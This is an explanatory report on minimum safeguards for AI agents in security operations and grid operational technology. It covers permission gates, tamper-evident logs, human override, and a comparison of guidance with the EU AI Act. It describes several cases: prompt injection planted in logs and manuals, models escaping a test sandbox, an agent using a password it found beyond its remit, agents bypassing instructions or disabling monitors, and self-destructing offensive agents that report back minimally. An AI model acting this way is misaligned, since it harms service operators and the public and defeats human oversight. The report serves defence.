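# Minimum controls for AI in high-stakes cyber operations

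## AI in security operations and what a minimum control is

Minimum controls for AI in cyber operations are the safeguards an organisation needs before it lets an AI system act on networks where a wrong action could stop an essential service. Such networks are security-critical systems, which could cause serious harm if they were compromised or took a wrong action. Examples include the control network of an electricity grid and the identity system of a national agency. The operator is the organisation that runs the AI in its own systems, and the vendor is the company that supplies the AI.

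Much of the AI in this field rests on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A model alone returns only text. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, memory and permissions, so its output can close an alert or take a computer off the network. Since autumn 2026, US federal documents have used "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI of any level of ability, a change that MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) attributes to the Trump administration.

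### Three settings

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. Detection software raises alerts, and first-line analysts triage them by deciding whether each is noise or a possible attack. The vast majority are noise, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), and many get no human attention. In a Dropzone AI survey reported in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, 55% of alerts were never investigated, and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. Dropzone sells AI for this work, so its figures are best treated as rough.

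Products such as Microsoft Security Copilot address that backlog. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes the common design, in which software retrieves a batch of logs or alerts, passes them to an LLM and requests a classification, a summary or a recommended response. Agents also carry out the response. Strike48, another vendor, polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 74% had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May, but only 30% let them act with high or full autonomy. Another 47% have humans execute or preapprove the actions, and 23% let agents act within defined boundaries. Dropzone's survey found that 39% of respondents had AI in full production, so the adoption figure depends on the survey question.

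Operational technology (OT) is the computers that control physical equipment such as substations, pumps or valves. Engineers often sort these systems with the Purdue model, which runs from level 0 (sensors and actuators) to levels 4 and 5 (business networks). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Some local controllers already run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold the process in a known safe state. Vendors also build devices with models that predict changes in grid frequency.

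*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes most current automated cyber defence in operational technology (OT) as fast automation that follows fixed rules, and agents that choose their own response as largely conceptual or early-stage. Today's systems typically act only on the network, by isolating a segment or blocking a source. They are not allowed to act on protection logic or physical switches without human authorisation. There is pressure to loosen these limits because a grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while human procedures take minutes or longer.

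US Army Cyber Command began building AI agents in April 2026 for a handful of roles, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and has since mapped out a defensive team of agents that includes network analysts. Some agents now work alongside people on the Army's part of the Defense Department network. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that a human remains in the loop for all of this work, according to MeriTalk. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days work that took an officer six months, which suggests that the incentive to remove the human will be strong.

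Public evidence on offensive use is thinner and comes mostly from press reports. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times story that the US National Security Agency (NSA) is using the model for offensive operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the agency to adapt the model, though it is unclear whether they take part in live operations. Other states also appear to be using AI offensively. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that a China-linked group had used the company's Claude model for espionage with minimal human input.

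The Army is also developing an offensive programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Biddle (2026) obtained documents, reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, that describe agents able to navigate an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the project page calls for "minimal human oversight", and the agents are designed to report back as little as possible and destroy themselves afterwards. Nobody outside the programme seems to know whether a working tool exists. If one does, commanders would have little ability to recall the agents, and investigators would have few records to examine.

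### A running example (invented)

A hypothetical regional electricity distributor carries power from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses. Its security operations centre (SOC) receives 1,200 alerts a day. An AI agent reads each alert and can label it as benign or suspicious, isolate an office computer from the network, or cut the data link between the control centre and a substation. Four analysts are on shift at all times, and each can handle six alerts an hour.

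Together the analysts can handle 4 × 6 × 24 = 576 alerts a day. The other 624, or 52%, are either closed by the AI or left unread. A rule that a human must check every alert therefore could not be met unless the distributor more than doubled the number of analysts on shift.

The agent's three actions have very different consequences when they are wrong. If it takes an employee's computer offline, the employee loses an hour or two. If it cuts the link to a substation, electricity keeps flowing because the protection equipment on site works independently. But operators at the control centre can no longer monitor or control the substation, and a crew has to drive out to switch anything. A wrong "benign" label has no effect that anyone notices at the time, and an intruder can keep working.

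### How harm arises

An AI can do harm because it is mistaken, because an attacker manipulates it, or because it takes actions nobody instructed it to take.

Mistakes are the best measured of these. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company network with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack, and had an LLM triage the resulting alerts. The model removed 90% of the false positives that it saw, but it also removed 31–44% of the attacks. Canale treats the positive results as best cases because the simulation, unlike real networks, logs everything and links every identity correctly.

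Results look much better in other tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted true from false alerts with 98% accuracy on one benchmark and 97.1% on another. But both benchmarks are small. The second had 35 alerts, only five of which were real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of those five. Accuracy also overstates how well a model detects attacks when most alerts are false, since a model that called every alert benign would have scored 86% on the second benchmark.

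Canale's rates would be attractive but dangerous for the distributor. If nearly all of its 1,200 daily alerts were false, the model would remove 90% of them and leave roughly 120, far fewer than the analysts can handle. But if the alerts included ten real attacks in a year, the model would also remove the alerts for three or four of them.

Manipulation needs an adversary, and here it mainly takes the form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data the AI reads to make it follow their instructions. Security logs are an unusually easy place to plant such text because the attacker writes part of them. The log of a login attempt, for example, includes whatever user name the intruder typed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore argues that such systems should treat logs as untrusted input. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests on synthetic logs, defences reduced the success rate of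 these attacks but did not stop them all. Canale also found that cover stories in fields the attacker controlled made the model erase more attacks than it did unprompted.

Attackers can also plant text in sources other than the logs. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories. An adversary corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired employee under time pressure accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. At the distributor, an attacker who faked convincing signs of a compromised substation might get the agent to cut the link.

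Uninstructed action involves no attacker, and the AI may even be succeeding at its task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, during testing and into other organisations' systems in what Just Security calls a "dogged pursuit of a narrow evaluation task". In a milder version at the distributor, an agent would find an administrator's password in a log file and use it to inspect a machine outside its remit, because that is the quickest way to resolve an alert.

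These categories overlap. An agent that obeys planted text is also doing something its operator never asked for. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. For example, better training data may reduce mistakes, but it does not stop an attacker from writing to the log.

### Controls and minimum controls

A control is any technical or organisational measure that makes a harmful event less likely or limits the damage it does. A control is a minimum control if the operator should not switch the system on without it. One way to test this is to imagine the control missing and ask whether a single ordinary failure could then stop the service or go unnoticed, with nothing else to catch it.

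By this test, an accurate model is desirable but is not a control. The leaders in Strike48's survey ranked proven accuracy first among their conditions for trusting an agent with autonomy (57%), followed by a full audit trail (53%), technical enforcement of limits rather than mere instructions (46%), a precisely defined scope (44%) and a reliable way to undo any action (40%). The last four would still help if the model were wrong or an attacker were steering it. Thapa and colleagues similarly define operational trustworthiness as a property of the whole workflow, which has to stay bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable under manipulation, missing data and emergency time pressure.

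The right number of minimum controls depends partly on whom they bind. Just Security proposes eight guardrails "at minimum" for private firms that might run AI cyber operations for the US government. The eight include a shutdown capability and tamper-proof logs, but also contract penalties and reports to Congress, which no operator can impose on itself. Official guidance, much of it voluntary, sets different minimums.

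No single control covers mistakes, manipulation and uninstructed action together. If the distributor relied on human approval alone, an analyst with independent evidence would catch many mistakes. But a manipulated agent would give the analyst a persuasive, false summary, and an agent that had found another route would never file a request. Strict limits on the agent's actions would block the unauthorised route whatever the agent's motive, but they would not prevent a wrong "benign" label, because the agent has permission to apply labels. Logs do not prevent any of these failures, but without them the distributor might never learn that the failures had happened.

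In the version of the control that Canale recommends, a fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts to analysts without consulting the model, and the model may close the rest only when its stated confidence is at least 0.9. In Canale's experiments, the model then dismissed none of the 25 attacks it decided in three simulated worlds, but it dismissed four in three new ones. That is a large improvement on losing a third or more. The distributor could do the same without adding staff, because it needs the AI to close only about half of its alerts and can leave the more dangerous-looking half to people. But the complete pipeline detected only 17% of attacks of types held out from its tuning, and limiting what a model may close does not help with an attack that never raises an alert.

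### The seven controls

Several of the controls rely on cryptographic hashes and signatures. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A signature proves that the holder of a given key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. The signer computes it from the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature does not prove that the file is safe.

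The first control limits what the AI can do. A permission gate, which is software outside the AI, checks every requested action and allows, refuses or holds it. An agent that can rewrite its own permissions could get around the gate, so the operator also needs to bar self-modification, meaning any lasting change that an AI makes to its own weights, memory, instructions, tools, code or permissions. Legitimate changes then have to come from outside as model updates, and the live system should install only those with a valid signature from an approved source. A badly tested or poisoned model can still have a valid signature, so training and testing have to stay separate from live operations, with the gate blocking any path between them that the agent could use. People need an override, the power to refuse, reverse or stop the AI's actions. They will hesitate to use it unless there is a fallback,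 a tested way to keep the service running by fixed rules or by hand. The fallback is easier to build and rehearse when the limits keep the AI's role small. Reversing an action, or finding out later whether the gate or the update check failed, depends on a tamper-evident log, in which any later change or deletion can be detected. The log is trustworthy only if the gate stops the agent from rewriting it.

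## What official guidance and law ask for

None of the main official texts contains all seven controls. Three sets of voluntary guidance that cyber security agencies published between December 2025 and October 2026 together address all seven, though some only in part. Binding law covers less. The EU AI Act requires human override and logging for high-risk systems, but only from December 2027, and AI used solely for cyber security mostly falls outside that category.

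### Guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA wrote the December 2025 principles for AI in OT with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. BP, Cisco, Darktrace and other companies contributed. The principles are intended for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and the agencies state that following them is voluntary.

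The agencies' firmest advice is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because an LLM can produce a plausible but false answer. "Safety" here means physical safety, such as preventing injury from a dam or a treatment plant, which the agencies distinguish from cyber security. Where AI controls equipment, they want a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it.

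The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The operator should decide in advance how poorly the AI has to perform before that happens. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would then need.

The agencies prefer network designs in which the OT network sends data out and the AI has no standing connection back in. Under such a design, the hypothetical distributor's agent could still read data from the substations, but it would have to ask a person, or software inside the control network, to cut a substation's link.

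Some of the advice concerns purchasing, because OT devices increasingly arrive with AI built in. Operators should ask vendors what the AI does, where the model is hosted and whether the device works without an internet connection. The contract should also specify when the operator can switch AI features off. This advice matters because operators can't apply any of the seven controls to a model they don't know about.

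The agencies recommend testing AI on dedicated infrastructure, then on realistic non-production systems, and only then on live ones. They want operators to log inputs, outputs and times, and to give the AI an identity clearly distinct from those of people and other machines, but they don't ask for the logs to be tamper-evident. They also ask operators to validate updated models but don't mention signatures.

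### Guidance on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026) with CISA, the NSA and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It addresses government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for the developers, vendors and operators of agents. Its recommendations create no legal duties.

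The six agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. A central service should check the agent's authority at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at start-up. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the designers or the operator, not the agent, should decide which actions qualify. The agencies also want operators to stop agents from changing their own privileges and to require agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. If an agent becomes unpredictable, the operator should be able to restore an earlier, known-good version.

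One of the agencies' scenarios shows how several of these controls work together. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies' recommendations would stop the log cleanup at two points, by denying agents write access to logs and by holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

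The guidance says organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and CISA (2026) made a similar point when it announced the publication. Examples include US Army Cyber Command's agents and the reported offensive use of an Anthropic model by the NSA, one of the guidance's six authors, which would be hard to call low-risk.

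The guidance is not entirely consistent about whether agents should do only low-risk work. Its conclusion advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low‑risk tasks", which implies that riskier ones may follow. It also recommends requiring both a person's approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work.

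For the distributor, the strict version would rule out letting the agent cut a substation's link, and might even rule out letting it label alerts, because a wrong "benign" label can hide an intruder. Under the gradual version, the distributor could start with labels and let the agent isolate office computers once its tests supported that. The gradual version fits the rest of the guidance better, but it depends on good tests, and the agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security.

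### Guidance on agents that act without instruction

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published the third document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, 2026), on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. Four days later, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses SI to adopt them, especially those protecting national security systems.

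The practices centre on what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If the distributor's agent used an administrator's password that it found in a log, that would be a control incident. If an intruder planted text in the log that led the agent to cut a substation's link, that would not be a control incident, because the agencies treat prompt injection as an instruction.

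In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, criticises this boundary. The piece counts roughly 30 reports of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, which four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience. The piece also notes that the guidance recommends monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest here, but an operator would need to monitor those accounts whatever caused the agent to misbehave.

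NIST seems to have left out prompt injection because it plans to address the topic elsewhere. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a two-part update of its general incident-response guide. One part would cover cyber security incidents involving AI systems, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST may also update its guidance on managing logs. For now, an operator has to combine the October practices with older guidance to cover both manipulation of an AI system and actions the system takes without instruction.

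The practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. For preparation, NIST assumes that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. It therefore recommends giving agents only the access they need, limiting their network connections to a strict list of permitted destinations, and having a way to stop them quickly. Operators should test these controls before relying on them, and should use AI systems as test attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm a critical system.

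During an incident, the agencies want affected agents to shut down automatically and similar agents to pause, according to National Law Review's summary. They ask for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Without one, an agent that could disable its own monitor could continue unobserved.

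Before restarting an agent, the operator should rebuild it from verified copies of its weights, code and tool settings, and confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

According to a National Law Review article, these voluntary practices will probably become the benchmark for judging whether an organisation designed and deployed AI reasonably. That is plausible, since contract drafters and insurers need definitions to work from. The article also calls the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents, but the NSA and CISA had already co-written such guidance in May.

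### Technical standards

Technical standards are more specific than guidance. They are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

NIST has been adapting two of its general security frameworks to AI. SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must choose from, and an overlay is a selection of those controls for one type of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including one for single agents and another for groups of agents. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The overlays may be more useful to the distributor because they deal with individual controls, while the profile mainly helps an organisation set priorities.

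The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a baseline for AI security, TS 104 223, in 2025. The standard builds on a British government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Provisions that use "shall" are mandatory for anyone claiming to meet the standard, and those that use "should" are recommendations. ETSI wants AI systems to have only the permissions they need and wants operators to log what the systems and their users do. It also asks developers to keep separate environments for development and to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release.

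With its hashes, the ETSI baseline comes closer to authenticated updates than the OT principles do, but a hash is weaker than a signature because an attacker who can replace both the model and its published hash can make the two match. CISA and its partners list the ETSI baseline among the leading technical standards for AI, but caution that current international standards mainly suit ordinary IT rather than OT.

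### The EU AI Act

Most of the relevant duties in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, relate to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for the uses listed in Annex III, some of which are in critical infrastructure, and AI built into products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it. In this report's terms, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is the operator.

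The EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in Annex I products moved to 2 August 2028. The new dates apply to deployers as well as providers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

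Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers chose fixed dates that do not depend on when technical standards are ready, so companies should not plan on another extension. But a system in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems that public authorities use. An operator that installed an agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid the high-risk rules for years. Vendors replace their models often, so there will probably be disputes about whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

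Five articles bear on the minimum controls:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state.
- **Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cyber security, including resilience to attempts to poison the training data or the model.
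- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to keep their logs for at least six months as well, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The text of Article 14 sets a strong requirement for human override, but it does not explain how a person could intervene in a system that acts within milliseconds. The Omnibus relaxed a general duty to train staff in AI but kept the competence requirements of Article 26, as Mondaq notes.

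The logging rules are weaker, because none of these articles requires tamper evidence. The six-month retention minimum is also fairly short. TechRadar reports that one unauthorised action by an Anthropic model went undetected for 72 days and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by one of its models. Investigators who started after four months would have two months before the operator could lawfully delete the earliest records.

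The Act gives the other controls less attention. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as an optional way to make a system robust. It requires protection against tampering but does not specify signed updates. It also allows systems to keep learning after they go on sale if the provider limits the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later operation. Limits on a system's actions appear mainly in recital 73, which refers to built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but do not create duties.

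### What the AI Act leaves uncovered

The larger problem is that much of the AI in this report would not count as high-risk. Annex III covers AI in critical infrastructure only when it is a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property. It also says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify.

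The distributor's agent triages alerts and responds to intrusions, so it would most likely fall outside Annex III, even though it can cut off the control centre's view of a substation. If the distributor also used the agent to predict dangerous equipment faults, it would no longer serve cyber security alone and might become high-risk. The classification therefore depends more on the system's intended purpose than on the damage a wrong action could do. That gives vendors a reason to describe their products as purely for cyber security.

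Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, fills part of this gap by requiring electricity distributors and many other essential organisations to manage cyber risks through measures such as incident handling and backups. Those duties cover the network an agent runs on, but the directive has no specific rules on overriding an agent or preventing it from modifying itself.

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who operates it. A private contractor running an agent solely for a defence ministry would therefore be exempt. The exclusion would not automatically cover a national agency's identity system, which usually also serves ordinary administration.

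Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a binding US policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive's January 2023 version, like the 2012 original, expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents would not need this review. The law of armed conflict and the normal chain of command would still apply to them, but neither specifies technical controls such as a shutdown mechanism or a tamper-evident log.

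### Comparing the texts

The table below uses this report's definitions of the seven controls. "Partly" means that a text recommends something narrower than the full control. The AI Act column covers only high-risk systems.

| Control | OT principles (Dec 2025) | Agent guidance (May 2026) | Key practices (Oct 2026) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent from the five articles; recital 73 only |
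| Fallback without AI | Recommended | Partly: safe failure and reduced operation | Absent | Recommended: one route to robustness |
| Human override | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, mainly as shutdown | Required |
| Tamper-evident logs | Partly: logs only | Partly: agents cannot write to logs | Recommended | Logs required; tamper evidence absent |
| Bar on self-modification | Absent | Partly: privileges and running code | Partly: persistence and copying of weights | Absent |
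| Authenticated updates | Partly: validation only | Partly: trusted components and code checks | Partly: verified copies after an incident | Absent by name; protection from tampering required |
| Separate training and testing | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent |

All four texts include some form of human override and logging. The three guidance documents also recommend limiting what the AI can do and testing it away from live systems. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because CISA and the NSA helped write all three.

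The differences partly reflect the settings each document was written for. OT engineers have long had to plan for the loss of automation, and the OT principles give fallback the most attention. The October practices are mainly for AI developers, who can usually stop a test without interrupting an essential service. If the distributor followed only those practices, it could shut down a misbehaving agent quickly but would have no plan for the 624 alerts a day that its analysts cannot read.

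Of these controls, a ban on self-modification has the least support. The May guidance comes closest. It would prohibit an agent from changing its own privileges, and it recommends checking the agent's code and task definitions for alterations. It also recommends monitoring the agent's memory but would not prohibit the agent from changing it, so an agent could still carry an attacker's planted instructions from one task to the next.

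## Limiting the actions an AI can take

An AI agent behind a permission gate can act on other systems only by requesting an action, which separate software carries out if the gate allows it. The gate applies the same rules whatever the reason for a request, so it does not have to determine whether the agent made a mistake, was manipulated or acted without instructions.

### How a permission gate works

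Suppose the hypothetical distributor's agent concludes that an intruder controls a computer in the billing department. Its request to isolate that computer goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** The agent sends a message in a fixed format that names the action, the target and the duration, such as "isolate computer B-117 for four hours".
2. **Identification.** The gate works out which agent sent the message, usually by checking its signature.
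3. **Lookup.** The gate searches a list of permitted actions and refuses any request that is not on it.
4. **Conditions.** The gate compares the request with the limits for that action. It might check that B-117 is an office computer and that few others are offline. These facts have to come from the distributor's own records, because a manipulated agent could supply false ones.
5. **Decision.** The gate allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person to decide.

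If the gate allows the request, separate software isolates the computer using credentials that the agent never sees. The approval covers only the exact message the gate checked. Otherwise, an agent could get permission to isolate B-117 and then change the target.

Gates can also control what an AI reads. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) describes a "query broker" for security teams that search their logs with Microsoft's tools. When the AI proposes a search, the broker checks it against approved templates, limits its time span and the number of results, and sends sensitive searches to a person. These searches can't change anything, but a broad one can still expose private data, run up a large cloud bill or mislead an analyst. De La Cruz and colleagues claim only that the design is plausible and ready for controlled evaluation.

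### The reference monitor

The idea of a gate is much older than AI agents. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. He required three properties of any implementation:

- **Always invoked:** no route to the data or device avoids the check.
- **Tamper-proof:** the programs under its control cannot alter it.
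- **Small enough to analyse:** people can examine and test it completely.

For the distributor, "always invoked" means its network equipment accepts isolation commands only from the software behind the gate. A tester can check this by sending a command from the agent's machine, and by switching off the gate to confirm that every request then fails. To make the gate tamper-proof, the distributor would run it on a separate machine with administrator accounts that the agent cannot use. The tester would try to edit the gate's rules from the agent's account.

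Testing can prove more when there are fewer cases to check. If an agent can take three actions and each depends on six yes-or-no conditions, there are 3 × 2⁶ = 192 cases, and a program can test them all in seconds. Adding one more condition to each action doubles the number of cases.

A cheaper approach is to write the limits into the agent's prompt, the text that gives the model its task. "Never cut a substation link without approval" is an example. Such an instruction has none of Anderson's properties:

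- It is not always invoked, because nothing forces the model's output to comply with it. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.
- It is not tamper-proof, because the model reads it alongside log entries and other text that an attacker may have written.
- It is not small enough to analyse, because its effect depends on all the model's weights. Even identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the agencies also note.

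Instructions are still useful, because an agent that usually follows them sends fewer requests that the gate has to refuse. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules as well as hard limits outside the model. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy. The second agent might notice a suspicious plan that fixed rules would miss. But nobody can fully analyse that agent, and the same planted text might manipulate both agents, so the second agent works better as a supplement to the gate than as a replacement for it.

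### Identity and least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that each person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. To apply it to an agent, the operator must be able to distinguish that agent from everyone else. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and keeping a register of agents and their roles. Systems should refuse any agent or key not on the register.

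The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar interim advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials that cover only its task. Operators should count every key and open login session as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that agents should always run in a sandbox that controls what they can communicate with on the same machine and over the network.

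A scenario from ASD's ACSC shows what can happen without these limits. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for them.

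### The action catalogue

The gate's list of permitted actions should define each action, not only name it. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends a catalogue, written before deployment, that lists for every action the assets it touches, its benefit and side effects, the approval it needs, its maximum duration, how to undo it and what to record. An entry could be "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes". "Block suspicious traffic" would be too vague because it leaves open which traffic, for how long and on whose approval.

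The distributor's catalogue might look like this, with invented limits:

| Field | Label an alert | Isolate an office computer | Cut a substation's data link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets touched | One alert | One machine on the office list | One link to the control centre |
| Side effects | A wrong "benign" label hides an intruder | An employee loses an hour or two | Staff cannot monitor or control the substation remotely |
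| Conditions | "Benign" only for lower-risk alert types | At most five computers offline at once | All other links working; no repair crew on that part of the grid |
| Approval needed | None | None | Control-room engineer, every time |
| Maximum duration | None | Four hours, then automatic reconnection | 30 minutes, then the engineer decides |
| Way to undo | Reopen the alert | Reconnect at the network switch | Reconnect from the control centre, or send a crew |

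Reconnecting an isolated computer automatically after four hours limits the harm from a mistaken isolation, but it also gives a real intruder access again if nobody has reviewed the computer by then. The distributor can accept that risk for five office computers because one analyst could review them in about an hour. The risk would be harder to accept for a substation, so the engineer makes that decision.

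The method for undoing an action has to work after the action has taken effect. If an AI disconnects a substation's data link and the only switch for the link is inside the substation, a command to reconnect it cannot get there, and the distributor has to send a crew.

ASD's ACSC advises operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. An analyst can easily reopen an alert that an AI has wrongly labelled "benign", but will probably not do so without a reason to suspect the label. The catalogue of allowed actions therefore permits "benign" labels only for certain alert types.

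The catalogue is only as accurate as the records it is based on. If the control room starts using an office computer as a backup terminal and nobody updates the records, the gate will still let the agent isolate that computer.

### Estimating the risk of an action

In September 2026 the NCSC outlined a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, explains the reasoning in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker needs a working exploit and a way to avoid detection. Besides the technical work, a defender has to convince colleagues that an automated change will not break something they depend on.

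The framework helps defenders identify and automate the lowest-risk actions. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, these often involve advising a person rather than affecting a system directly. The distributor's agent would then recommend cutting a link and leave the action to an engineer. This reduces the risk only if the engineer checks the advice against independent evidence, which the tired employee in Thapa and colleagues' scenario did not do.

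Chismon says that more research is needed on how to prove deterministically that "low-risk" actions really are low-risk. ITPro reports two of his examples: whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, and whether it could examine a program and establish every network call it could ever make. The first seems harder to achieve with logs alone, since they record only the routes that clients have used. A connection that engineers need only during a major storm might not appear in a year of records.

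A good track record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the distributor has isolated 100 office computers without causing an unexpected outage. If each isolation had a 3% chance of causing one, the chance of such a clean record would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the record cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%. The record is even weaker evidence about isolations that an attacker provokes, because the attacker can choose the computer and the moment.

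Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, proposes a compromise in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*. Organisations would approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with a clear owner for each asset, deterministic checks and tested ways to undo the action. People would still approve changes with broad or uncertain effects. This would remove a lot of delay, but someone must still decide which actions are low-risk, and Chismon says nobody can yet prove that an action is.

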